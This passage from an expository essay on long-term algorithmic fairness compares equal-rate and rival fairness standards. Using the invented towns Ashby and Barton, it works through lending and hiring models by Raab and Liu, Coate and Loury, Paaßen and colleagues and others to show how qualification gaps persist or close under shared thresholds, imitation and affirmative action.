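The first theorem by Somerstep and colleagues partly answers this objection. In their model, a shared rule can't produce equal rates if one group faces higher costs and the groups are otherwise alike. Equal rates under a shared rule are therefore some evidence that costs are similar, unless another advantage offsets the difference. The objection is stronger when a bank keeps the rates equal by offering bigger incentives in Barton, because the equality then depends on people there doing more. Measures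 such as equal recourse do not fully solve this either because, as Gohar and colleagues note, such measures estimate the effort people would need to make in future and ignore the effort they have already made.

### Different preferences

Groups might also differ in what they want. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of an advertising platform that predicts who wants to see an advertisement. If more men than women are interested in professional football, few people would want the platform to equalise their interest. Credit is less clear-cut. A community in which many people object to paying interest might have few residents with a credit history, and raising its qualification rate to the average could mean pressing people to borrow despite their beliefs. John Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity allows for such differences because it requires similar prospects for people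 with similar talents and a similar willingness to use them.

But willingness can depend on earlier decisions. In the lending simulation by Palit and colleagues, men and women respond to past approvals in the same way, but men start out wealthier, and wealthier groups apply more. When the simulated lender aimed for equal true positive rates, the share of women who received a loan in each period peaked at 5–7% and then declined, in one version to 1.8%, while the share of men rose to 9–12%. Women had gradually stopped applying, so someone who looked only at the applications might have concluded that they did not want loans.

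The simulation shows that a difference in behaviour can arise without a difference in tastes, but not how often this happens in reality. Equal rates are easier to defend as a goal where nearly everybody wants what qualification brings, such as a decent job, than where people reasonably want different things.

### Which groups?

Raab and Liu acknowledge another difficulty. In their model, a group is a set of people who learn only from one another, and they doubt that legal categories such as race and sex always correspond to such groups.

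This can affect the result of an audit. Suppose the law recognises two categories of people, and people in the same town are equally likely to be qualified whatever their category. If each category makes up half of Ashby and half of Barton, both have a qualification rate of 0.4, and an auditor who compares them finds no gap. If 80% of one category lives in Ashby and 80% of the other in Barton, the rates are 0.52 and 0.28, and the auditor finds a gap of 0.24. The gap between the towns is 0.4 in both cases. Raab and Liu also ask whether policies that depend on a demographic category could lead its members to start copying one another, which would make the category a group in their sense.

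Legal categories still matter, because people suffer discrimination for their race or sex whether or not they learn from one another. An auditor could compare both towns and legal categories, but averages can still hide differences within each group. Barton could reach Ashby's rate of 0.6 with one neighbourhood at 0.9 and another at 0.3. Similarly, in one version of Palit and colleagues' simulation, the average wealth gap between men and women was fairly small, though it varied widely from run to run, while a quarter of the men and a sixth of the women never received a loan.

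Comparing smaller groups helps up to a point. Gohar and colleagues criticise existing definitions of long-term fairness for poorly supporting people who belong to several protected groups at once. But a group of one person has a qualification rate of either 0 or 1, so rates could be equal across all possible groups only if everyone was qualified or nobody was. Anyone who adopts the standard therefore has to choose which groups count, and justify that choice with reasons from outside the model.

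### Rival definitions

Other definitions of long-term fairness avoid some of these objections. To see where they differ from the equal-rates standard, suppose a regulator must choose one of four ten-year programmes for Ashby and Barton, whose qualification rates start at 0.6 and 0.2. The figures are invented.

| Programme | Final rate in Ashby | Final rate in Barton | Change in Ashby | Change in Barton | Qualified people accepted over ten years, Ashby / Barton |
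|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 0.70 | 0.25 | +0.10 | +0.05 | 84% / 84% |
| Equal training | 0.70 | 0.30 | +0.10 | +0.10 | 84% / 90% |
| Stricter in Ashby | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.20 | +0.20 | 75% / 90% |
| Training and easy credit | 0.85 | 0.50 | +0.25 | +0.30 | 90% / 95% |

A regulator who wants equal qualification rates has to choose "Stricter in Ashby", even though both communities would have higher qualification rates under "Training and easy credit".

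**Equal accumulated benefit.** Gohar and colleagues describe a definition based on the share of a group's qualified people that the institution accepted over the whole period. The result can differ from that of a test applied in each round. Suppose the bank lends to every qualified applicant in the first year, 90 in Ashby and 10 in Barton. In the second year, there are 10 qualified applicants in Ashby and 90 in Barton, and the bank lends to half of them in each group. It satisfies equal opportunity in both years, but over the two years it has lent to 95 of 100 qualified people in Ashby and only 55 of 100 in Barton.

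By this standard, the regulator should choose "Fixed threshold", because the bank accepts 84% of qualified people in both places. The definition does account for what happens along the way, but under the same-features assumption, a bank that never changes a shared threshold always passes, even if Barton's qualification rate never rises.

**Equal gain in qualification.** *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (Lear and Zhang, 2025) compares how much each group's members can expect their qualifications to change while a policy is in force. "Equal training" passes the test of equal gain because both communities gain 0.10.

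Lear and Zhang also divide the difference between the groups' gains into three parts by comparing the actual policy with two imaginary ones. Under the first, the bank refuses everybody, so any difference in gains must come from the environment, such as a factory closure in Barton. Under the second, people move through life as they do under the actual policy, but each step counts only the gain that a refusal would have brought. Comparing the actual policy with the second isolates the direct effect of loans. Comparing the second with the first isolates a delayed effect, which arises because earlier loans have left people better or worse placed to gain later. A regulator could use this division to judge how much of a widening gap to blame on the bank, which it couldn't do from the qualification rates alone.

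The direct effect is closely related to benefit fairness, the principle that people who would gain equally from a loan should have the same chance of getting one, regardless of group. In simulated lending, Lear and Zhang's method reduced the difference in gains more than three existing methods did, and it changed the direct effect more than the delayed one. Adding benefit fairness tended to reduce the lender's returns.

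Equal gains leave the original inequality in place, because

final gap = starting gap + (Ashby's gain − Barton's gain)

Lear and Zhang therefore offer a second version with an imaginary earlier period, in which both groups have the same qualifications. Ashby's head start then counts as part of its gain, so Barton has to gain 0.4 more than Ashby over the ten years. The standard is then equal rates again, which brings back "Stricter in Ashby". The choice between the two versions depends on whether the bank owes Barton anything for a gap that already existed when the bank arrived.

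*Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (2026) uses a related but looser standard, which allows the groups' average scores to differ by up to a chosen amount after the policy takes effect. In the bank example, a community's average score is 2s − 1, so a limit of 0.1 on the score gap would permit a qualification gap of 0.05. Only "Stricter in Ashby" would meet that limit. Allowing a small gap is more practical than requiring exact equality, but the average score is a poor guide if the scores themselves are unfair to one community.

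**The best outcome for the worst-off**

A regulator who follows Rawls in accepting inequalities that benefit the worst-off group would choose "Training and easy credit", because Barton reaches 0.5. A regulator who agrees with the philosopher Harry Frankfurt that what matters is that everybody has enough would also choose it, if 0.5 is enough.

Palit and colleagues compared goals of this kind, applied to wealth, in their simulation. Each simulated person's chance of default stayed fixed, so the lender could not change qualification rates. When the lender had to keep the wealth gap between men and women small, the final gap averaged 47 units, and the lender kept about two-thirds of the profit it made with no fairness goal. When it had to raise the wealth of the poorer group as far as possible, the gap averaged 3,082 units and profit fell by more than 80%. Palit and colleagues treat the large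 gap as a failure, but it doesn't show how wealthy the poorer group became, which someone who cares about the worst-off would want to know.

Anyone who prefers "Stricter in Ashby" to "Training and easy credit" has to explain what Barton gains from Ashby's decline. One possible answer is that if people from both towns bid for the same houses, better access to credit in Ashby could price Barton's residents out. Mittelstadt and colleagues list other harms that equality may prevent, including stigma and conflict. Evidence could support or undermine these claims about the effects of inequality in a particular case. If the regulator could find a programme that brought both communities to 0.7, it would not have to choose between equal rates and the best outcome for Barton.

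## How can a gap persist when the classifier ignores group membership?

In the model that Raab and Liu published in 2021, a gap in qualification rates between two communities can last forever, even if they differ only in their starting rates. This can happen even though a bank with one threshold treats a qualified person in Barton exactly as it treats one in Ashby, and people in both places have the same reasons to become qualified.

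### Copying the neighbours

The bank in the model knows how credit scores relate to repayment in the region as a whole, and it resets its threshold φ each round with the formula given earlier. A higher score always means better odds of repayment. The score curves, the bank's payoffs and the sizes of the communities stay fixed, and no community starts with everybody or nobody qualified.

The residents know much less than the bank. They judge whether qualifying is worthwhile by looking at the people around them, and they copy only members of their own community. Someone whose friend became creditworthy, got a loan and now runs a small business may decide to do the same. But if their neighbours got loans without being creditworthy and seem to be doing well from speculative investments, they may conclude that qualifying is a waste of effort.

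Each combination of qualification and decision has a "success" value, which measures how strongly it attracts imitators. The values are the same for everybody. In Raab and Liu's main simulation they are:

| | Accepted | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Unqualified | 5.5 | 0.1 |

An unqualified person who gets a loan does best of all, like the neighbours with the speculative investments, but a strict bank makes few such loans. Write W₁ for the average success of qualified people and W₀ for that of unqualified people. With T and F again standing for the true and false positive rates,

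W₁ = 1.0 × T + 0.5 × (1 − T)

W₀ = 5.5 × F + 0.1 × (1 − F)

T and F are the same in both communities, so W₁ and W₀ are too. The next qualification rate comes from the replicator equation, a standard model of how behaviours spread by imitation:

s(t+1) = s(t) × W₁ / W̄, where W̄ = s(t) × W₁ + (1 − s(t)) × W₀

W̄ is the average success in the community, so qualification spreads when qualified people do better than average. Raab and Liu base their use of the equation on work by Jonas Björnerstedt and Jörgen Weibull, who derived it from a model in which people switch to behaviours according to how popular and successful those behaviours are.

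### The ratio that never changes

The unqualified share follows the same rule with W₀ in place of W₁:

1 − s(t+1) = (1 − s(t)) × W₀ / W̄

Dividing the first equation by the second removes W̄ and leaves

s(t+1) / (1 − s(t+1)) = (W₁ / W₀) × s(t) / (1 − s(t))

The left side is the odds that a resident is qualified. Each round multiplies these odds by W₁/W₀. This factor changes as the bank moves its threshold, but it is the same for every community in a given round, so the ratio of Ashby's odds to Barton's stays constant. If the qualification rates start at 60% and 20%, the odds start at 1.5 and 0.25, and their ratio stays at 6 in every later round.

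Raab and Liu's two main results on persistence follow from this. By their Theorem 5, a gap can neither appear nor vanish in a finite number of rounds, because the rates are equal in one round if and only if they are equal in the next. Their Theorem 10 extends this to the infinite future, provided the system approaches an equilibrium at which W₁ = W₀. They prove Theorem 10 with a linear approximation near the equilibrium. The constant ratio gives a shorter argument, since two rates strictly between 0 and 100% cannot be equal if their odds differ by a factor of 6. The ratio also determines the size of the final gap.

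With an odds ratio of 6, the gap between the rates is largest, at 42 percentage points, when they are 71% and 29%, and it shrinks towards zero as both rates approach 0% or both approach 100%. Theorem 10 therefore needs its condition about the equilibrium.

### Sixty and twenty per cent

In the main simulation, the bank has the same payoffs as before, and the score curves are centred at 1 and −1. Suppose Ashby and Barton are equally large and start with qualification rates of 60% and 20%. The overall rate is 40%, so the bank sets φ at 0.091. W₁ is then 0.909 and W₀ is 0.843, and the odds in both communities rise by 7.8%. The table shows the rounds that follow.

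| Round | Ashby qualified | Barton qualified | Odds in Ashby | Odds in Barton | φ | W₁/W₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 20.0% | 1.500 | 0.250 | 0.091 | 1.078 |
| 1 | 61.8% | 21.2% | 1.618 | 0.270 | 0.060 | 1.037 |
| 2 | 62.6% | 21.8% | 1.677 | 0.279 | 0.045 | 1.017 |
| 3 | 63.0% | 22.1% | 1.706 | 0.284 | 0.038 | 1.008 |
| Limit | 63.4% | 22.4% | 1.734 | 0.289 | 0.031 | 1.000 |

As more people qualify, the bank lowers its threshold and lends to more unqualified people, which makes qualifying look less worthwhile. The process stops when the overall qualification rate is 42.9%. By then the gap has grown slightly, from 40 to 41 points, and the bank lends to 58% of Ashby and 30% of Barton, although it has satisfied equalised odds in every round.

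Other payoffs change the final rates but not the odds ratio. With a second set that Raab and Liu simulate, the same two communities would end at about 96% and 78%, a gap of only 17 points. With a third set, an unqualified person does equally well with or without a loan, while a qualified person does well with one and badly without. The bank is also very cautious in this case. If the overall qualification rate is above 46.6%, it rises until everybody is qualified, and if it is below, it falls until nobody is. Communities that start at 60% and 20% would both fall to zero, which would close the gap.

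### The average is stable, but its split is not

The rates stop changing when W₁ = W₀, because neither behaviour then attracts more imitators than the other. In the main simulation this happens only at the threshold φ ≈ 0.031, which the bank chooses only when the overall rate is 42.9%. Neither condition depends on how the overall rate divides between the communities, so rates of 43% and 43% are an equilibrium, as are 63% and 22%, or 80% and 6%.

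Raab and Liu prove that W₁ − W₀ can be zero at no more than two thresholds. An equilibrium can be stable only where a slightly higher threshold makes qualifying more attractive. If the overall qualification rate falls below such an equilibrium, the bank becomes stricter, qualified people do relatively better, and the rate recovers. In the main example, each round removes about half of the remaining distance to equilibrium, so the rate does not overshoot.

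The overall qualification rate can recover from a shock even if the community that suffered it does not fully recover. Suppose a factory closure in Barton lowers its qualification rate from 22.4% to 20.4%. The bank raises its threshold in both communities, and the overall rate returns to 42.9%. But Barton recovers only to about 21.3%, while Ashby rises to 64.6%. Ashby's gain makes up for most of Barton's loss in the overall rate, and the gap between the communities is now 43 points.

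In Raab and Liu's terms, the equilibrium is stable against changes in the overall rate and neutrally stable against changes in how that rate is split between the groups. A beneficial shock would therefore last just as a harmful one does. If a new employer in Barton raised the qualification rate there by two points, part of the reduction in the gap would remain after the overall rate had settled.

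### A looser threshold for everybody

To help Barton without treating the communities differently, a regulator might ask the bank to relax its threshold for everyone for a while. Raab and Liu call this a universal subsidy. Suppose the bank lowers φ by 0.2 for one round, starting from the equilibrium qualification rates of 63.4% in Ashby and 22.4% in Barton. More unqualified people get loans and prosper, their neighbours copy them, and the rates fall to 57.7% and 18.5%. The gap narrows to 39 points, but only because Ashby's rate falls further than Barton's. When the bank returns to its usual rule, the rates return to 63.4% and 22.4%, and the overall rate to 42.9%.

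Theorem 14 in the paper establishes this to first order, ignoring effects proportional to the square of the change in the threshold. Raab and Liu suggest that a temporary subsidy would probably have to be large to have a permanent effect. The odds ratio allows a stronger conclusion. Any shared threshold, however generous, multiplies the odds in both communities by the same factor, which leaves the odds ratio unchanged. Since the odds ratio and the overall rate together determine both communities' rates, a temporary change can have a lasting effect only if it pushes the overall rate towards a different equilibrium. The main simulation has no other equilibrium. The second set of payoffs does have one, but it is at zero, and both communities' rates fall towards it if the overall rate drops below about 10%.

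Making the looser rule permanent does not help much either. If the bank always sets φ at 0.2 below its most profitable level, people respond until W₁ = W₀ again, which requires the same threshold of 0.031 as before. The overall qualification rate then has to fall to 33.5%, with about 52% of Ashby and 15% of Barton qualified. The gap narrows to 37 points, but a smaller share of each community is qualified. This outcome depends on the payoffs, in particular the 5.5 for an unqualified borrower, although the constant odds ratio does not.

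### How much depends on copying?

The shared threshold contributes to the lasting gap, because separate profit-maximising thresholds would lead both communities to a qualification rate of 42.9%. But Raab and Liu also simulate the kind of response that Zhang and colleagues assumed, and in that simulation a shared threshold does no lasting harm.

In that simulation, a qualified person stays qualified in the next round with probability 0.8 if the bank accepts them and 0.1 if it refuses. An unqualified person becomes qualified with probability 0.5 if accepted and 0.2 if refused. These probabilities are the same in both communities. If the bank accepts 84% of qualified people and 16% of unqualified people, then 69% of the qualified remain so and 25% of the unqualified become qualified. The difference between these shares is 0.44, so the gap between the communities' qualification rates in the next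 round is 0.44 times the current one. Wherever the bank puts its threshold, the gap shrinks by at least 40% a round.

The two models differ in how an unqualified person becomes qualified. In the probability model, this is equally likely whether the person's neighbours are mostly qualified or not. Under the replicator equation, when W₁ is larger than W₀, the net share of unqualified people who become qualified is

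s × (W₁ − W₀) / W̄

which is nearly proportional to s. In the first round of the example, it is 4.5% in Ashby and 1.5% in Barton. Barton's residents are no less willing to copy a successful neighbour, but they have fewer qualified neighbours to copy.

The argument that a gap can persist under a shared threshold therefore depends on an assumption about how people learn. This assumption is more plausible for behaviours people consider only after seeing others do them, such as applying to a distant university, than for those anyone can find out about and do alone. Paying a bill on time is probably closer to the second kind, although knowing why it matters for a mortgage may not be.

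### When acceptance raises later success

A shared rule can preserve a gap even without copying. *Dynamic fairness* (Paaßen, Bunge and colleagues, 2019) assumes that places are scarce and that getting one improves a group's later prospects. Loans could improve those prospects if borrowers use them to add to their community's wealth.

Everybody in this model has a score, and an institution accepts the n people with the highest scores. These are also exactly the people who would succeed, so the institution makes no mistakes. T is 1 and F is 0, and the acceptance gap equals the qualification gap. Scores within a group follow an exponential distribution, in which most people score low and a few score very high. The groups' average scores change according to

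next average = (1 − α) × current average + β × share of the group accepted

Here α is the fraction of the score that people lose each round, for example because living expenses use up their savings, and β is the gain from acceptance.

In Paaßen and colleagues' example, a group of 100 and a group of 200 compete for 50 places. With α = 0.5 and β = 5, both groups could keep an average score of 1.67 indefinitely. But if the smaller group starts at 1.6 and the larger at 1.7, the smaller group gets about 15.5 places in the first round, less than the 16.7 that would match its share of the population. That lowers its average relative to the larger group's, and in the fifth round it gets 12 places. By the tenth round it gets practically none. The larger group then has an average of about 2.5 and keeps all the places, and the institution is still perfectly accurate.

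The gap grows whenever β times the difference in acceptance rates exceeds α times the difference in average scores. In the first round, the acceptance rates are 17.3% and 15.5%, so the gap gains about 0.09 and loses 0.05.

Such a small lead is enough because places are scarce. When only one person in six gets a place, the threshold lies far out in the tail of the distribution. A group whose average score is 1% lower then gets about 1.8% fewer places per person, which is more than enough to reproduce its disadvantage. Paaßen and colleagues show in an appendix that equality is unstable whenever there are places for less than 1/e (about 37%) of the population. With 120 places for the 300 people, a small gap would close by itself, but a group that had already fallen to zero would stay there.

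This mechanism fits selective colleges and sought-after jobs better than it fits Raab and Liu's bank, which lends to everyone it expects to be profitable. Paaßen and colleagues use their model to show that accurate decisions can sustain inequality in some settings, and they do not present it as realistic. They find that equal acceptance rates would lead the groups back to equality in their model.

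A gap does not always persist, even when places are scarce and acceptance has a benefit. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* studies a college that gives priority to "high-type" applicants, the equivalent of qualified people here. Suppose Ashby and Barton have 100 applicants each, of whom 60 and 20 are high types, and the college has 40 places. It gives 30 to Ashby and 10 to Barton, so every high type has the same chance of a place. If the next generation has 80% high types among those who attend and 20% among those who do not (invented figures), the rates become 38% in Ashby and 26% in Barton. The gap shrinks from 40 points to 12. Unlike in the tail of the exponential distribution, a small difference in qualification does not produce a disproportionate difference in later chances.

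In *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies*, chance keeps opening gaps between identical groups, especially in small populations, but on average these gaps close. They close more slowly when attending college makes a bigger difference. A lead that arose by luck can become permanent, however, if members of the leading group get even a slight extra chance of becoming or remaining high types, perhaps through better-connected friends. Raab and Liu's model, by contrast, needs an initial gap and cannot explain where it came from.

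### Some contact between the communities

Raab and Liu think the weakest assumption in their model is that groups are strictly closed. They conjecture that even fairly weak exchange between groups would equalize qualification rates in their default setting. They expect lasting gaps to be more robust in models where several institutions make different kinds of decisions about the same population.

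The odds ratio makes the conjecture easy to check in a simple case. Suppose that in each round, after people have copied their neighbours, 5% of each community copy somebody picked at random from the whole region. Copying within a community leaves the odds ratio unchanged, but copying across the region always reduces it because it moves the two rates towards each other. Once the overall rate has settled at 42.9%, the gap shrinks by 5% a round. Any amount of mixing, however small, would eventually close it.

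The gap may take a long time to close. At 5% mixing it halves about every 14 rounds, and at 1% about every 69. If the bank retrains once a year, half the gap would remain after about 69 years at 1% mixing. Raab and Liu are probably right about the limit, but the closed-group model may still describe the first few decades well.

*Evolution of social norms for moral judgment* (2022) models copying in a similar way, with a parameter that runs from 0, where people imitate only their own group, to 1, where they imitate anybody. When people copy freely across groups, mixing changes the frequency of behaviours much faster than differences in success do. At the bank's equilibrium there is no difference in success, so nothing opposes the mixing.

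Other models include forces that oppose the gap. In a 2006 working paper for the Santa Fe Institute, the economists Bowles and Sethi extend a 1977 model by Glenn Loury in which segregated social networks make it harder for a less affluent group to acquire skills. In their model, group inequality can last for generations without discrimination or differences in ability if segregation is great enough. The inequality cannot last once integration passes a threshold, but contact between the groups below that level is not enough to end it.

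A toy example shows how such a threshold can arise. Suppose people acquire a skill only if at least half of their contacts have it. At first, everyone in Ashby has the skill and no one in Barton does. A share m of each person's contacts comes from the whole region, and the rest come from their own community. If Barton has 20% of the region's population, then 0.8 × m of a Barton resident's contacts are skilled. No one in Barton acquires the skill until m reaches 62.5%, when everyone there does.

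If Barton has 80% of the population instead, the same amount of mixing has the opposite effect. Once mixing exceeds 62.5%, fewer than half of an Ashby resident's contacts are skilled, and Ashby loses the skill. If the communities are equal in size, the gap persists unless mixing is complete. Bowles and Sethi likewise find that the threshold does not simply rise or fall with the disadvantaged group's share of the population, and that this share affects whether integration brings both groups to a high level of skill.

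The gap in Paaßen and colleagues' model also persists under weak mixing. Without mixing, a small gap in their example grows by about 40% a round. Small gaps would begin to shrink only if more than 28% of each group's average score came from the population as a whole. Raab and Liu's conjecture therefore depends on a special feature of their equilibrium: nothing pushes the communities apart or holds them at a particular distance.

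Real contacts are also far from random, because people tend to associate with others like themselves, which sociologists call homophily. Reducing homophily does not always help. In *Social Learning with Endogenous Information and the Countervailing Effects of Homophily* (2026), people learn from the results of one another's choices, so what a group can learn depends on what its members have tried. Whether homophily helps or hurts there depends on the costs, the information available and how densely people are connected. In models where people find jobs through referrals, by contrast, reducing homophily is clearly beneficial.

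*Inequality's Economic and Social Roots* (2025) points out that groups can keep different norms even when they live close together and have friends in common, because people's friends still mostly belong to their own group. Whether friendships across groups close the gap depends on how people respond to their friends' choices. Suppose the qualification rate is 63.4% in Ashby and 22.4% in Barton, and 30% of everyone's friends live in the other community. On average, 51% of an Ashby resident's friends are qualified, compared with 35% of a Barton resident's. If people copy a friend at random, these become the new rates, and the gap falls from 41 points to 16 in one round. If people instead do what most of their friends do, and everyone's friends match the average, the gap grows to 100 points because everyone in Ashby qualifies and no one in Barton does.

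## What if people become qualified only when it pays?

In Coate and Loury's model of the labour market, people qualify if the expected reward is greater than the cost of qualifying. Their neighbours' behaviour has no effect, unlike in Raab and Liu's model. A shared threshold then closes the gap between two otherwise identical communities in a single round. Lasting gaps come from employers who set a different threshold for each group.

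### The reward for qualifying

The employer in the model offers two jobs, and the more demanding one is worth ω more than the ordinary one to every worker, qualified or not.

Workers first decide whether to become qualified, knowing what it would cost them, and then meet employers at random. An employer sees a worker's group and a noisy test result, and gives the worker the demanding job if the result is above a threshold φ.

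A qualified worker gets the job with probability T and an unqualified worker with probability F. Qualifying therefore pays for anyone whose cost is less than ω × (T − F), and a group's qualification rate is

s = G(ω × (T − F))

where G(x) is the share of people whose cost is at most x. With the score curves from the bank example, the reward changes with the threshold as follows.

| Threshold φ | T | F | Reward for qualifying, as a share of ω |
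|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 99.9% | 84.1% | 16% |
| −1 | 97.7% | 50.0% | 48% |
| 0 | 84.1% | 15.9% | 68% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 2.3% | 48% |
| 2 | 15.9% | 0.1% | 16% |

The reward has a single peak, at the score where the two curves are equally high. People have little reason to qualify if an employer hires nearly everybody or almost nobody.

### Two curves and a false belief

The threshold depends in turn on the qualification rate. An employer that uses group membership sets φ for each group with the bank's formula, but replaces the overall rate with the group's own. The higher the employer believes that rate to be, the lower the threshold.

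Coate and Loury draw both responses on one graph, with the threshold on the horizontal axis and the qualification rate on the vertical axis. The employer's curve slopes downwards. The workers' curve rises and then falls, as the reward for qualifying does. Every crossing is an equilibrium, because the employer's belief about a group leads to a threshold that makes the belief correct. An equilibrium is stable if the employer's curve is the steeper of the two there.

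If the hump rises above the employer's curve anywhere, the curves cross at least twice at rates above zero. A rate of zero is also an equilibrium if nobody can qualify for free. An employer that thinks nobody in a group is qualified gives none of them the demanding job, so none of them has a reason to qualify.

Two groups with the same costs and the same test have the same pair of curves, but they can end up at different crossings. Suppose 60% of people are qualified in both Ashby and Barton, and employers have the same payoffs as the bank. Employers set the threshold φ at −0.31, which makes the reward for qualifying 65.9% of ω. They then come to believe, wrongly, that only 20% of people in Barton are qualified, so they raise the threshold there to 0.58, and the reward in Barton falls to 60.5% of ω. Anyone in Barton whose cost lies between those two rewards stops qualifying. If 40% of people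 have costs in that range and 20% have lower costs, Barton's qualification rate falls to 20%, which makes the employers' belief true.

This example requires 40% of people to have costs within a band about five points wide. If costs were spread evenly between zero and ω, both communities would end up about 64% qualified from any starting belief, except a belief that fewer than one person in 10,000 was qualified. Coate and Loury prove that self-confirming stereotypes are possible, but how common they are depends on the costs people actually face.

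An employer who understood all this could not end the stereotype alone. Workers don't know which employer they will meet, so one employer's lower threshold hardly changes their reward for becoming qualified. If Barton moved to the higher crossing, its workers would get better jobs and employers would have more qualified people to choose from. Fang and Moro (2010), in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, call this a coordination failure. Ashby would lose nothing, because the two groups in this model don't affect each other, and Fang and Moro remark that they could live on separate islands.

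Later models that Fang and Moro survey link the groups' incentives. In one by Moro and Norman, the two kinds of job complement each other and wages respond to the supply of skills. When more people in one group qualify, people in the other have less reason to qualify. The groups' interests then conflict, and the disadvantaged group cannot simply copy what the other does.

### One threshold for both communities

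Suppose a law requires employers to use a single threshold, with Ashby still at 60% and Barton at 20%. If the communities are equally large, the threshold is 0.09, and the reward for qualifying is 68% of ω in both. Since 60% of people have costs below 65.9% of ω, Barton's rate rises from 20% to at least 60% in one round and equals Ashby's from then on. Raab and Liu's main simulation uses the same starting rates, scores and payoffs to the institution, but the gap there never closes.

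The models differ because the formula for s does not include a community's previous qualification rate, so each generation makes its own decision based on the threshold. Under imitation, by contrast, a community with few qualified people has few examples to copy, however large the reward.

Real decisions probably combine the two. A teenager in Barton deciding how hard to study may respond to the rewards but learn about them from local adults. Fang and Moro describe a model by Chaudhuri and Sethi in which how hard it is to acquire skills depends on how skilled a person's peers are. In such a model, a shared threshold would give Ashby and Barton the same reward, but skills would still be harder to acquire in one town than in the other, so the gap could outlast the first round. Chaudhuri and Sethi find that, under some conditions, enough integration between the groups makes it impossible for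 stereotypes to survive.

A shared threshold also does not guarantee a high rate. If 90% of workers came from Barton, the overall rate would start at 24% and the threshold at 0.46, which gives a reward of 63% of ω. Some people in Ashby who used to qualify would no longer find it worthwhile, so Ashby's rate would fall even though the two rates would end up equal.

If becoming qualified is harder in one group than in another, or the alternatives are better, equal rewards do not produce equal qualification rates. *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior* (Jung, Kannan and colleagues, 2020) studies a court that wants to minimise crime. People decide whether to commit a crime by comparing it with their other options, such as legal work, and these options are better in some groups than in others. The court sees noisy evidence and knows each defendant's group. The paper shows that the court should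 still require the same strength of evidence for everybody, which also gives every group the same error rates.

A group's crime rate would help the court guess who is guilty, but no individual controls that rate. If the court used it, a person's own choice would affect the verdict less, which would weaken the deterrent. An employer who wanted to maximize qualified workers rather than profit would likewise set φ to 0 for both communities, because the reward for becoming qualified is greatest there. Even if the court ignores group crime rates, they can still differ in Jung and colleagues' model, because the same deterrent works less well on people with worse alternatives.

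Competition for scarce places can add to such differences. *Strategic Costs of Perceived Bias in Fair Selection* (2025) finds that strategic behaviour widens disparities when selection is highly competitive, for example when ten candidates compete for each place.

### Could anyone enforce a shared threshold?

Coate and Loury thought a single threshold was the simplest remedy for stereotypes, but they rejected it as unenforceable. A regulator can see who got the demanding job, but to check the threshold, it would also have to see everything the employer relied on, including impressions from interviews. Their example is an outsider trying to judge whether a university applied the same standard in two tenure decisions.

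Coate and Loury were writing about human judgement. An employer that decides by algorithm can record each applicant's features and score, along with the threshold in force. A regulator with access to the system could rerun the applications with only the group changed and see whether any decision changed. According to *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019), algorithms make discrimination easier to prove, or at least can do so if the way people design them is regulated. So it seems a regulator could now enforce the rule Coate and Loury dismissed, at least where an algorithm makes the whole decision. This is an inference from their model and has not been tested.

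This remedy has limits. An employer could remove group membership from the algorithm but add postcodes, which would still separate Ashby from Barton. Fang and Moro cite work by Shelly Lundberg on companies that use variables correlated with race to evade monitoring of their hiring process. In her model, rules about outcomes may reduce inequality more effectively, though they put more workers in the wrong jobs. Managers may also override the algorithm for reasons they don't record. The remedy works only if people in Barton believe that the threshold has changed, since they have to invest in qualifying before they meet an employer.

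### Equal hiring rates and the patronising equilibrium

Coate and Loury modeled affirmative action as demographic parity in hiring, which a regulator can check from outcomes alone.

Whether a rule requiring equal hiring rates removes stereotypes depends on how a group's hiring rate changes when the threshold rises. Fewer people clear a higher threshold, which lowers the hiring rate. But if the threshold is below the level where the reward for qualifying is greatest, raising it also leads more people to qualify, which raises the hiring rate. If the first effect is always larger, each hiring rate corresponds to just one threshold. Employers can then hire equally from both groups only by using the same threshold, so both groups qualify at the same rate. The government can later withdraw the rule without changing hiring.

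As a rough guide, Coate and Loury expect this result if the test is a weak indicator of who is qualified, or if the average worker would find qualifying a poor investment even at the threshold where the reward is greatest. They add that the result could leave both groups worse off, because employers might come to think less of Ashby instead of better of Barton.

If neither condition holds, affirmative action can fail. In one version of Coate and Loury's example that fits their conditions, 70% of qualified people pass a test, 80% of unqualified people fail it, and everyone else gets an unclear result. Employers gain 2 from a qualified worker in the demanding job and lose 3 from an unqualified one, so they accept people with unclear results only from groups in which at least half are qualified. The job is worth 0.7 to a worker, and the costs of qualifying are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

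Employers think well of Ashby applicants and accept even those with unclear results. Qualifying raises an Ashby applicant's chance of getting the job from 20% to 100%, which is worth 0.56, so 56% of people there qualify. Employers think less of Barton applicants and accept only those who pass. Qualifying raises their chance from zero to 70%, which is worth 0.49, so 49% qualify. Both beliefs are correct, and the small difference between them produces hiring rates of 65% in Ashby and 34% in Barton.

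Everyone employers hire from Barton is qualified, compared with 86% of those they hire from Ashby. Fang and Moro describe Fryer's extension of the model, in which this kind of selection can later reverse the employer's view. Minority workers who passed the stricter first test may then be more likely to win promotion.

Now the government requires equal hiring rates, and 95% of workers come from Ashby. Employers start to accept unclear results from Barton, but this raises its hiring rate only to 59%. They can close the remaining gap by refusing some Ashby workers with unclear results, at an expected loss of 0.28 each, or by hiring Barton workers who failed the test, at a loss of 3 each. Because Ashby is 19 times as large, employers would have to refuse 19 Ashby workers, at a total expected loss of 5.3, to narrow the gap as much as hiring one more Barton worker would. They therefore hire some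 of the Barton workers who failed.

That weakens the reason to qualify. If people in Barton who fail have a chance α of getting the job anyway, the reward for qualifying there shrinks from 0.56 to 0.56 × (1 − α). In the first round α is 14%, and the qualification rate falls to 48%. Employers have to accept more failing applicants to keep the hiring rates equal, so the rate falls again. The process ends here:

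| | Ashby | Barton before the rule | Barton under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 56% | 49% | 44% |
| Hired for the demanding job | 65% | 34% | 65% |
| Hired among those who fail the test | 0% | 0% | 21% |

Coate and Loury call this a patronising equilibrium. Employers hold people from Barton to a lower standard because they think them less qualified, and the lower standard keeps them less qualified. Equal qualification rates of 56% would also be an equilibrium, but an unstable one. If the government withdrew the rule, employers would go back to accepting only those who pass, since fewer than half of Barton's people are qualified.

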